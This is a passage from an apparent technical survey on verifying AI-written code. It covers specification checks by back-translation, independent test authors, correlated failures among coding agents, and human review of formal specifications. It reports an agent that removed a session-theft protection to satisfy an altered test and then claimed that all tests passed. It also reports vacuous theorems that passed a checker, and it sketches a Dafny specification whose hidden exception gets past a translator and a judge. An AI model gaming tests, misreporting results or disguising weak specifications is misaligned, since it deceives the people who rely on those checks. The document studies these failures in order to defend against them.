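| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95.6 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.3 |

DeepSeek gained 27 points on Lean, though it ran with its reasoning mode off. Gemini gained less than a point in Isabelle and Rocq and nothing in the other two languages. A single call to Gemini with hints also beat the best version of claimcheck with Sonnet in all four languages, so choosing a better judge helped more than adding a translator. The researchers didn't test Gemini on the version that worked better for Sonnet, where the judge sees only the English, but Gemini had little left to gain on this benchmark.

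An earlier comparison favored another method over back-translation. In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had people label model-written Lean statements of problems from China's college entrance exam, then used the model DeepSeek-V3 to check the statements in three ways. *Precision* is the share of positive verdicts that are right, *recall* is the share of positive cases found, and F1 combines the two.

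| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

The figures make most sense if a positive verdict means "faithful", because Yu and colleagues elsewhere use "false positives" for faulty statements that their checker accepted. On that reading, for every 100 faithful statements, the direct judge accepted all 100 along with about 37 faulty ones, while back-translation accepted 50 along with about 4 faulty ones. Back-translation was far too strict, but the statements it accepted were more likely to be faithful. However, one sentence in *Mathesis* links the low recall to missed inconsistencies. If a positive verdict instead means "faulty", back-translation missed half of the faulty statements, which is a bad result.

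LeanScorer, their own method, performed best and uses no back-translation. One model call lists the problem's conditions and conclusions, and another compares each with the Lean statement. The direct judge in this study was also told to reason step by step, unlike the yes-or-no judge that claimcheck beat by 8.2 to 9.8 points. This difference may partly explain why the studies disagree. But when Amster and colleagues removed the translator and let the judge explain its verdict, the judge did worse than the yes-or-no judge with hints, so claimcheck's gain didn't come from letting the judge explain.

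Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, found little difference between judging specifications of Java methods directly and translating them back into English first. They measured how often each approach scored a faithful specification above an unfaithful one, where guessing would give 0.5. The direct judge scored 0.622 and plain back-translation 0.610. Back-translation scored 0.618 when the texts were compared clause by clause, and 0.659 when the model was also shown the Java method's signature and documentation. The direct judge had that context too, so the fairest comparison is 0.659 against 0.622, a small advantage for back-translation.

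### Specifications written to look right

The faults in the claimcheck benchmark are mostly artificial and often easy to spot. 92% of the faulty statements in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq simply negate the correct one. All the statements are short enough to read in one go. The Dafny faults are more varied, but the researchers left out Clover's 60 examples in which the docstring and specification are weakened together. Those two texts often still agree, so claimcheck would have nothing to detect.

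Ordinary English can also hide a fault that is visible in the formal text. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a Java method inserts an element into a list. One candidate specification crashes when the element is `null`, Java's marker for a missing object, because of how it tests equality. The back-translation described the element at that position as one that "equals the inserted element", which matches the requirement, and the judge gave it a perfect score. The researchers found the fault only when their tool ran the specification on test inputs.

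Yu and colleagues found something closer to a specification that only looks right. Their model, trained partly on a language model's verdicts, sometimes wrote a Lean theorem that included the problem's conditions and conclusion but left only `True` to prove. Some of these theorems passed LeanScorer, apparently because they had all the expected parts. The model they started from made the same mistake, so their training may not have caused it. A blind translator might well have noticed that such a theorem proves nothing, but Yu and colleagues didn't report how back-translation did on these cases.

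Nobody in these studies wrote specifications deliberately to deceive the translator or the judge. A crude trick would probably fail. If a specification requires the absolute value for every input except −7919, an accurate translation will mention the exception. An author could make it less conspicuous by giving the condition a harmless name:

```
predicate Valid(x: int) { x != -7919 }

method Abs(x: int) returns (r: int)
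  requires Valid(x)
  ensures  r >= 0 && (r == x || r == -x)
```

A translator might write "for any valid integer, returns its absolute value", which a judge could easily accept. The specification is strong, so DafnyCert wouldn't flag it either. In an example this simple, a good model would probably look up the definition of `Valid`, but in a real project the exception could depend on a chain of definitions in several files. The benchmark doesn't test even the simple version, because none of its Dafny programs defines a helper function or predicate.

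Replacing each name with its definition before translation would prevent this particular trick. Clover already gives methods neutral names such as `foo`, because GPT-4 could sometimes guess the right program from a descriptive name alone. But expanding every definition makes a long specification even longer, and the translator then has to choose which of its many conditions to mention.

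## Giving the checks to an independent author

Back-translation examines a specification that somebody has already written, and often that somebody is the *builder*, the model that also writes the program. A more direct precaution is to have a separate author write the specification or the tests. Two authors can be separate in at least three ways:

- *Independence of context* means that the checker never sees the builder's code, tests or reasoning.
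- *Independence of model* means that the checker is a different model from the builder.
- *Independence of incentive* means that the checker gains nothing when the builder's work passes.

A second copy of the builder's model, started in a fresh conversation, doesn't share the builder's context, but it is still the same model. A rival company's model is a different model, but reading the builder's code gives it some of the same context. Either one may also share the builder's incentive to get checks to pass, if its training rewarded it whenever a check passed.

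### Older rules for human checkers

Engineers wrote similar rules for people long before AI agents existed. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Roughly, the checkers should not have developed the software, a separate organisation should manage them, and the developer should not control their budget. The National Academies describe the aim as letting the checkers work without interference. One edition of the standard (IEEE, 2005) requires more intensive and rigorous checks for more important software. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, likewise requires more checks, and more independence in them, for more critical software.

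*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts the IEEE rules to AI agents. Technical independence becomes independence of context and, optionally, of model. Managerial independence means the builder's control program can't start, configure or stop the checker. Financial independence becomes independence of incentive, because an AI checker has no budget to protect but may have learned to prefer passing results.

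Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that the old rules for independence can fail when both sides use AI, because two companies with separate staff, managers and budgets can still license the same model. Choosing models from different vendors helps less than it seems to, because vendors train on much of the same public code.

Nobody seems to have measured what independent incentives add by themselves. The exploit model in *AlphaVerus* comes close to having the right incentive, since it succeeds only when a specification is bad.

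### How often two authors err together

Suppose one author writes programs, another writes specifications, and each makes a mistake on 5% of tasks. If their mistakes are independent, both err on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of tasks, or 0.25%. If the mistakes are correlated, the rate is

P(both err) = p² + c·p(1 − p)

where p is each author's error rate and c is the correlation. With c = 0.5 this gives 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%, which is more than ten times as high. When the programmer errs, the specification's author now errs as well 52.5% of the time, instead of 5%.

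Authors who never communicate can still have correlated errors. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are hard, and each author gets half of the hard ones wrong and all the others right. Each author then errs on 5% of all tasks, but both err on a quarter of the hard ones, which is 2.5% of all tasks, so the correlation is about 0.47. Ghanem's analysis builds on a model by Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that tasks that are hard for everyone produce this effect.

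As Fonseca and colleagues pointed out, an error in the specification hides an error in the program only if they match. In the search task from Verus-SpecGym, for example, suppose a program returns the last position of a value instead of the first. If the specification's only error is to forbid −1, the answer for a missing value, the verifier will still reject the program. The fault goes undetected if the specification also requires the last position, or if it allows any position.

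Ghanem proposes measuring a checker's independence by dividing how often it misses the builder's own faults by how often it misses faults that somebody else planted. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the checker is more likely to miss this builder's faults than the planted ones. Ghanem doesn't report measurements of this ratio, but other researchers have measured how often separately written programs fail together.

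### Twenty-seven students and forty-eight coding agents

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. This greatly improves reliability if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do, using programs written by 27 students at two American universities.

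Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same requirements, which had been cleared of many ambiguities in earlier use, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more random tests and compared 241 output values per test with those of a trusted program.

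Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. The students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used the original requirements and 69 combinations of five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

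On a million further tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. This comparison understates the problem, because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, raises the expected number of shared failures. Among the Pascal programs alone, there were 419 shared failures, compared with an expected 2.7.

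Ron and colleagues also measured the correlation between the failures of each pair of programs. Among the 21 programs that failed at least one test, 121 of the 210 pairs had a correlation of 1, meaning that both programs failed exactly the same tests. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs came from different coding agents. Changing the language didn't remove the overlap either.

Most of it came from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes *through* all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that *contains* them. For instance, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through them has radius 13, so a program with this mistake would report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. For two other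 conditions, the requirements were ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and some programs measured it differently from the reference program.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting the one very bad program, since the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures. Among the 48 programs, those written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed every test, so for this task, picking the right agent would have prevented more failures than mixing several.

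### Twelve models on 224 problems

One missile problem can't show how common shared failures are in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems of intermediate difficulty. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages and with three kinds of prompt, and the researchers kept the solutions that passed three basic tests.

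They compared the number of tests on which two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 4 of 20 tests, chance alone gives them 4 × 4 / 20 = 0.8 shared failures on average. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, 71.8% did. The calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so some of the excess arises because certain tests are hard for everyone. That helps explain the correlation, but a second author is still less likely to catch the first one's mistakes than if the two failed independently.

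Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the model helped most. The researchers calculated how much reliability majority voting would gain if failures were independent, and how much of that gain it achieved:

| Programs that vote | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
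|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models was therefore better than repeating one, but it lost more than half of the possible gain. The best single model, GPT-OSS, did better than any mixture, with a reliability of 0.98 alone and 0.97 in its best combination with another model.

Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they used totals such as the grid's size, rather than the values' positions, to determine whether values on a grid were connected. Counting shared test failures can therefore understate how much two authors have in common.

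It isn't clear whether more capable models will be more independent. The strongest models in this study failed less like other models did. But Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more correlated as capability rises.

Both experiments compare programs with other programs, and a specification should avoid some of the mistakes that programs share. It can require that some point lie within the given distance of all three radar points without its author working out how to find that point, so there is no opportunity for the mistake with the circle. Nogueira and colleagues also traced some shared failures to slow algorithms and exhausted memory, which don't affect a specification in the same way. But misread or ambiguous requirements can mislead both the programmer and the specification's author. So the correlation between a program and a separately written specification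 may well be lower than these figures, but probably not for mistakes about the requirements, which matter most here.

Knight and Leveson mention earlier work by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, who applied this idea to specifications. They had separate authors write two formal specifications of the same system and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote the program. In another project, one person wrote all the specifications in three different languages, so they differed in notation but not in author. Asking one model for the same specification in Dafny, Lean and Verus would have the same weakness.

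### A fresh context and a second provider

Sion and April tested independence of context and of model on three small Python services, each with ten requirements in ordinary language. They wrote a service for documents and payments themselves, Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote one for room booking, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote one for equipment loans.

Each service came with a correct program, a few tests that the builder could see, and a larger set of hidden tests. It also came with faulty versions (46 in total), each differing from the correct program by one small change. Every faulty version passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test.

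The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote its own program and tests for each service. A *verifier* with no access to the builder's conversation then wrote another set of tests. In the full version, the verifier wrote its first tests from the requirements alone. The researchers froze those tests, showed the verifier the builder's program and some mutants that its tests had missed, and let it add more tests. They repeated everything five times for each service.

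The next table gives the average share of planted faults that each set of tests caught. A *false oracle* is a test that fails a correct program.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents | Booking | Loans | All | False oracles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, requirements only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model, fresh context, requirements and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 1.0% |
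| Same model, fresh context, both stages | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, fresh context, both stages | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The same model in a fresh context did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on 1 and equally well on 34, a statistically significant difference. One fault that the builder's tests missed concerned *idempotency keys*, labels that a client attaches to a payment so that sending the request twice doesn't charge anyone twice. The requirements tie these keys to a user, but the fault tied them to a single login session. The builder's own code handled this correctly, but its tests never checked it. A similar fault affected the markers that keep a user's place in a long list. Over five runs, the builder's tests never caught either fault, while the model in a fresh context caught them in 6 of 10 cases.

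Working from the requirements alone also led the fresh verifier to raise questions about them. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the requirements for the documents service, such as whether an empty idempotency key is valid. The verifier raised that question in all five runs with both stages, and the builder never did.

Using a model from a second provider to write the tests did not help. GPT-5.5's tests caught the same share of faults as the builder's own, and they did no better than those of a fresh copy of Claude on any fault. This is only weak evidence that a different model has no benefit. Sion and April tried only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task, and it used about half as many tokens.

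A more basic problem is that the study did not test the case where a different model should be most useful, which is when the builder's model misreads a requirement and a second copy might misread it the same way. The builder never misread a requirement in a way that mattered, since all of its programs passed every hidden test. The planted faults therefore measured what the builder had left untested, and a fresh copy of the same model can supply the missing tests. Showing the verifier the code also did no harm here because the code was correct, although it did harm in the studies that used faulty code.

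False oracles were rare, but if a single failing test is enough to block a release, the tests from the full version with Claude would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. The original count was 14 because the software that ran the tests had a bug and failed every test that needed an input value. A builder helped expose the bug by refusing to change its program in response to these failures.

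### The Verification Contract

Sion and April would give the verifier more than a list of requirements. Their *Verification Contract* states what somebody must demonstrate before the software goes into use. This is a shortened and reworded part of their example:

```
Requirement    A user can read only documents they own.
Guarantee      No request by one user returns another user's document,
               including through search, lists and export.
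Guarantee      Nobody can read a document after its deletion.
Evidence       Tests over sequences of requests.
Evidence       Every mutant of an access check killed.
Open question  May an administrator read every document?
```

The guarantees resemble postconditions written in ordinary language. The evidence lines set how strong the checks must be, so a verifier can't satisfy the contract with one easy test per guarantee. For a critical guarantee, the evidence could be a formal proof. An AI other than the builder may draft the contract, and a person approves it before any program exists.

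The builder never sees the verifier's tests. When its program fails one, the builder receives the input, the output and the guarantee that the program violated, but no suggested repair. This makes it harder for the builder to tailor its program to the tests. The verifier doesn't repair the program, because it would then be judging work that was partly its own.

Sion and April gave their verifiers the requirements directly and didn't test the contract itself. Their results suggest that a good contract could be hard to draft. No model in the study asked whether an administrator may read every document, a question the example contract leaves open.

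### What an independent author has to know

Someone who writes tests without seeing the code needs another source for the right answers. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, examined what that source should contain. They wrote short requests for small Python functions. Each request seemed complete but could leave out what should happen in unusual cases. For each function, they also wrote a list of rules that covered these cases.

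One function, `clamp(x, lo, hi)`, should return the number `x` if it lies between `lo` and `hi`, and otherwise the nearer limit. The rules also require an error if `lo` is larger than `hi`, but the request doesn't mention this. A typical model-written program was

```
return max(lo, min(x, hi))
```

which returns 10 for `clamp(5, 10, 0)` when it should raise an error.

On the eight main tasks, Claude models wrote 48 programs from the requests, and 30 of them were faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the programs.

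| What the test author received | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 of 30 |
| The request, and room for twice as many tests | 3 of 30 |
| The request, and advice to list the expected behaviours first | 2 of 30 |
| The request, and advice to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The request, and the rules as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The request, and the rules as a list with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

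Rules that mention a missing check naturally help a tester find it. Doubling the number of tests or planning them first achieved little, because neither can supply information that the request leaves out. The written rules also kept the tester from copying faults from the programs it was shown. When Haeri and Ghelichi showed it 24 faulty programs, tests based on the rules still caught all 24, while those based on the request and general advice went from catching 7 to catching none.

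The size of the advantage is less certain than the table suggests. In a repeat through a different software interface, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught all 30 faulty programs with only the general advice. But rules also stop testers from inventing answers. In the same repeat, GPT-5.5's tests rejected 56% of the *correct* programs when it had only the general advice, and none when it had the rules. On 24 ordinary benchmark problems with clear descriptions, tests based on rules did no better than tests based on general advice.

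Somebody still has to write the rules. When Haeri and Ghelichi asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to derive them from the request, tests based on those rules caught only 47% of the faulty programs and none of the faulty versions of `clamp`. The rules covered the harmless case where `lo` equals `hi`, but not the case where `lo` is larger. When they specifically asked for error conditions, tests based on the new rules caught every faulty program but also rejected a third of the correct ones. The model could guess where the request was incomplete, but not always what its author wanted there. For example, one of its rules required Roman numerals to be in capitals, so a test rejected a program that accepted "iv".

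Haeri and Ghelichi gave the rules to the tester but not the programmer. In practice, someone with such a list would give it to both, and the programmer would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. The remaining danger is a rule missing from the list, because neither author would know about it, however independent they are otherwise.

### Using a specification to find faulty tests

A separately written specification can also expose mistakes in the tests, which matters because a coding agent may do something harmful to satisfy a wrong test. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes an agent that was explicitly told to keep a protection against stolen login sessions but removed it because an altered test required the removal. The agent then reported that all tests passed.

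SpecGuard looks for such conflicts before a coding agent starts work. One AI agent reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean that can compute the required output for a given input. Another agent translates the tests into Lean and is told not to correct them. A third writes a *connector*, which runs the specification on each test's input and compares the result with the test's expected output. If the two differ, Lean can prove that every program that agrees with the specification fails the test.

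In one task, Django should print years with four digits, so that year 1 becomes `0001`. Biyani and Dvijotham changed a test to expect `001`. The specification pads the year with zeros on the left to four digits, so it gives `0001` for year 1, and Lean confirms that this conflicts with the altered test. An agent that had seen the altered test first might have written a specification that allows three digits.

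The researchers altered tests in 349 tasks from SWE-bench, the collection of real software issues from which SWE-PROOF also draws. They compared SpecGuard with five direct judgments by a language model, decided by majority vote. Both methods used GPT-5.6 Sol in these results:

| | SpecGuard | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflicts with a Lean proof | 51.1% | None |
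| Conflicts declared absent | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0.0% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard found slightly fewer conflicts than the judge. Its advantage is that it usually reports when it can't decide, whereas the judge reported every conflict it missed as absent. Treating inconclusive results as warnings too would flag about 92% of the conflicts, but also about 24% of the unaltered tasks. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts, although the share with a proof was no higher.

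SpecGuard was less successful on conflicts that nobody had planted. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 of these from recent projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. SpecGuard reported a conflict in nine and gave a proof for eight of those. It missed one and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

The proofs depend on a translation into Lean that may be wrong. An expert read 60 certified conflicts and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In one task from the plotting library matplotlib, the altered test required an error where the description called for none. The Lean specification had no way to represent an error, so the connector declared that the test failed, regardless of what the test expected. The conflict was real, but the proof was vacuous because it would have succeeded for any test.

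SpecGuard also has to assume that the description is right, since a disagreement between a specification and a test doesn't show which one is wrong. The same model did all three jobs in each run, so the specification's author worked in a separate context but wasn't a different model. A separate context is probably enough when somebody else has altered the tests, but it offers less protection when the same model has also written them.

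## Human review of the specification

Most of the checks described so far leave a decision to a person, such as whether 0 rungs is an acceptable answer or what a program should do with an empty idempotency key. Many people who work on verification hope that humans will have to do little more than read a short specification, while machines check everything beneath it.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to write the proofs needed for formal verification, which take a lot of work by hand. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C. Nobody would have to read the AI's proofs, because a proof checker rejects invalid ones. The remaining difficulty would be stating the right properties, which takes expertise and care but much less work than writing the proof by hand.

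### One theorem, 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem comes close to this ideal. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof, which has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The statement itself fits in three lines:

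```
theorem FLT (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : n > 2)
    (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

`ℕ` stands for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `hn`, `ha`, `hb` and `hc` are names for the conditions. Anyone who remembers school algebra can compare this with the English version in a minute. Odd definitions or misleading names in the intermediate theorems would not matter, because the final statement uses none of them. Some mistakes in the statement would be noticed because they would make it impossible to prove. For example, without the condition `a > 0` it would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

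Theorems about software are rarely simple. *libshrincs* (2026) presents a C program for a one-time signature scheme, in which each key should sign only one message. The scheme is part of a proposal to protect Bitcoin against quantum computers. Language models wrote most of the Rocq proofs under human guidance, so the developers suggest that human reviewers focus on the definitions, the security property, the assumptions and the bound.

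The bound is easy to overlook. Security theorems typically have the form

Pr[an attacker forges a signature] ≤ ε

where ε depends on how much computing the attacker can do. Since no probability exceeds 1, a theorem in which ε comes out at 1 or more is true of every scheme, including a worthless one. The formula for ε may look respectable, so a reviewer has to put in realistic numbers and work it out.

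### Five thousand lines to read

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports how much people still had to read in a larger project. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, built programs that check the answers of automatic solvers. Verus relies on the solver z3 and accepts a program when z3 reports that certain formulas are *unsatisfiable*, meaning no choice of values makes them true. If z3 is wrong, Verus may accept a faulty program. A solver can support a "satisfiable" answer with values that anyone can try, but an "unsatisfiable" answer comes with nothing to inspect.

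Philipp's solution is to make the solver write down its reasoning as a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. Take four conditions on `x` and `y`:

1. `x` or `y`
2. `x` or not `y`
3. not `x` or `y`
4. not `x` or not `y`

A certificate needs two more steps. Step 5 concludes that `x` is true and cites conditions 1 and 2, because if `x` were false, condition 1 would make `y` true and condition 2 would fail. Step 6 concludes that the conditions contradict each other and cites step 5 and conditions 3 and 4, because with `x` true, condition 3 makes `y` true and condition 4 fails. The checker only has to follow these citations, which the solver had to find.

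The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of verified Rust. No person reviewed any of the code or proofs. A person decided what to build and read the specifications, whose length in lines was:

| What the specification covers | Isabelle | Copy in Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas like the four above | 26 | 276 |
| Formulas with arithmetic and other theories | 489 | 1,111 |
| Answer-set programs, a kind of rule system | 150 | 1,151 |
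| Fixed-size machine numbers and floating-point numbers | 895 | None |
| The last step of Verus's translation into formulas | 986 | None |
| **Total** | **2,546** | **2,538** |

That makes 5,084 lines, about 4% of what the agents wrote, or roughly a hundred printed pages. The 26 lines in the first row are close to the short specification hoped for. Reviewing the longer specifications also takes more background knowledge. For example, in the standard that solvers follow for fixed-size numbers, dividing by zero gives a number whose bits are all 1. A reviewer who doesn't know this could mistake a correct definition for an error.

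The second column exists because the fast Rust checkers can't use Isabelle's definitions directly, so the agents copied them into Verus line by line. Nobody proved that the copies match the originals. Philipp relies on reviews, and on tests that compare each Rust checker with a slower one generated from Isabelle. A person reviewing the copies therefore has to reread familiar definitions to look for small differences, which is tedious and easy to do badly.

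The guarantee also depends on up to 9,800 lines of code that no person read and no machine proved correct. They include the parsers that read input files, the code that prints results, and the tools that enforce the project's rules. A faulty parser can lead to a correct proof about the wrong formula. When a reviewer planted 18 faults in the parser for machine numbers, the agents' original tests missed 15. Three of the missed faults were dangerous, including one that made the parser read "greater than" as "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18. Philipp accepts unread parsers only because a second implementation or systematic mutation testing covers each one, and because everything users still have to trust is on a published list.

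### Reviewers who brought counterexamples

In addition to the reading, AI agents working in separate contexts reviewed the specifications by searching for counterexamples. The specification for the last step of Verus's translation failed four of its six such reviews, although the program built on it had reported complete success every time.

In the fourth review, an agent created a file containing an unusual symbol that two parsers split differently. The system then certified a false result. Each parser looked reasonable on its own, and the fault appeared only when both read the same text. Philipp considers this the best evidence for the design, because the agents' own tests had passed and only a reviewer with a specific counterexample found the flaw.

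Another gap in the specification was that the proof at first covered a checker's decision to accept or reject a certificate, but not the message it printed. Philipp's agents could change a checker to print "verified" for every certificate it rejected, and Verus still accepted the checker. The agents then extended the specification to cover the step from decision to message. A reader could easily miss the gap because the original theorem was correct and seemed to be about the right thing.

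Documents written by people also had errors. The project took some definitions from SMT-LIB, the standard language for such solvers. One published definition has a misplaced parenthesis, and another, taken literally, gives different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs. Many specialists must have read these definitions before.

Almost all of Philipp's agents used the same model, so separate contexts don't make their errors independent. Philipp thinks this matters less for proofs than for specifications and reviews, because different proof tools check the proofs. Philipp suggests using a second family of models. The person who reads the specifications is the only reviewer in the project who isn't a Claude model.

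### What freezing protects

After the reviews, Philipp *freezes* each specification so the agents implementing it can't change it. This prevents the problem in RULER, whose second stage could rewrite a postcondition after seeing the code. When Philipp tested the safeguards, the verified checkers withstood the tests, but the tools that enforce the project's rules had gaps, which the project then fixed.

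Freezing protects a specification's *integrity* by making sure the verifier uses the text that the reviewer approved, but it doesn't make that text correct. If a reviewer approves the weak `ensures r >= 0` for an absolute value function, the frozen specification stays weak until somebody notices.

An agent that can't work with a frozen specification may report a conflict and give evidence, but may not edit the specification. This rule is sensible, but it mostly exposes infeasible specifications, because those block the agent's work and give it a reason to complain. The agent has no such reason to report a weak specification.

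Philipp's own specification for the simplest certificates is weak in one respect. Its main theorem has the form

checker accepts certificate P for formula F ⇒ F is unsatisfiable

Logicians call this *soundness*. A checker that rejects every certificate satisfies it, because the "if" part is then never true. So does a checker that works properly except on certain formulas, where it rejects valid certificates. To exclude both, the specification would also need *completeness*:

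P is a valid certificate for F ⇒ checker accepts P

Philipp left this out deliberately. A wrongful rejection leaves the user without an answer but never produces a false one. The specification otherwise constrains rejection only through 14 worked examples and the benchmarks. In mutation tests of the Rust code, 96 mutants passed verification, and an AI agent classified 32 of them as merely rejecting more than they should.

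For a proof checker this is a reasonable choice, particularly when a second checker can expose the difference. For most other software, refusing to do the job is also a failure. Tegmark and Omohundro's example of an easy property was that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. A computer that locks out everyone, or just one employee, still has this property. The missing requirement, that everyone with valid credentials gets in, is harder to write because the specification has to list every good reason to refuse somebody, such as a suspended account or too many failed attempts.

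### Old tests as specifications

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes another approach, which doesn't require anyone to write a new specification for each program. With the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the specifications came from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. An automatic process converted these tests, taken from Google's OSS-Fuzz project for fuzzing open-source software, into formal specifications.

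A fuzz test usually has a small entry point like this one, written in C:

```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  parse_document(data, size);
  return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls a fuzz-test entry point repeatedly with different `data`. The formal version of the test covers every input below 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude proved it for 239 entry points.

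The part of the specification specific to one library is therefore about as short as that library's fuzz test. The meanings of "memory error" and "exits normally" depend on a formal model of RISC-V, a type of processor, and of the Linux environment. That model is much harder to review than a fuzz test, but all 239 proofs can share it, so one review serves them all. The proofs themselves are far too long for people to read. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of Rocq in total, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes of a billion lines.

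Using old tests also means that the specification comes from people who had no reason to make the proof easy, because they wrote the tests to find crashes, before Claude had to prove anything. The automatic conversion could still introduce errors, but it can't tailor a property to whatever is easiest for Claude to prove in a particular library.

Like the reusable conditions in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, these properties don't guarantee that a program does its job. In the example above, the test ignores the result of `parse_document`, so a parser that misreads every document passes as long as it doesn't crash. The proofs also don't cover functions that the tests never call, inputs above the size limit, or programs with several threads.

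Some fuzz tests check more than the absence of crashes. A test for a compression library could look like this:

```
packed   = compress(data);
restored = decompress(packed);
assert(restored == data);
```

Proving that the assertion never fails shows that no data gets lost, which is much of what people want from such a library. But a `compress` function that returns its input unchanged would also pass, without compressing anything. How much a proof establishes therefore varies between entry points and depends on what the test's author thought to assert.

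Even the generic properties were worth proving. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, which attackers can often exploit. Claude had to repair some libraries before it could complete the proofs, so those proofs apply only to the repaired versions and don't help people who use older ones.

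Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the format's published standard. Conformance covers what the code does as well as whether it crashes. The requirement came from a document that engineers had used for decades, but a person or a program still had to translate it into logic.

Another verified version of zlib shows why the level of a proof matters. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing it uncovered a buffer overflow in the Lean *runtime*, the supporting code that Lean programs need when they run. The proof didn't cover the runtime because it concerned the program as written in Lean. A proof about the compiled program, like those in Anthropic's project, should cover the supporting code that is compiled into it, but the theorem then refers to a detailed model of the processor, which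 people have to trust or review.

### Definitions behind a short theorem

A theorem can be short because the difficult parts are in its definitions. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use a task that shows this well. A program has to add two numbers stored as lists of bits. Leaving aside the condition that every item is 0 or 1, the theorem is:

```
str2int (add v1 v2) = str2int v1 + str2int v2
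```

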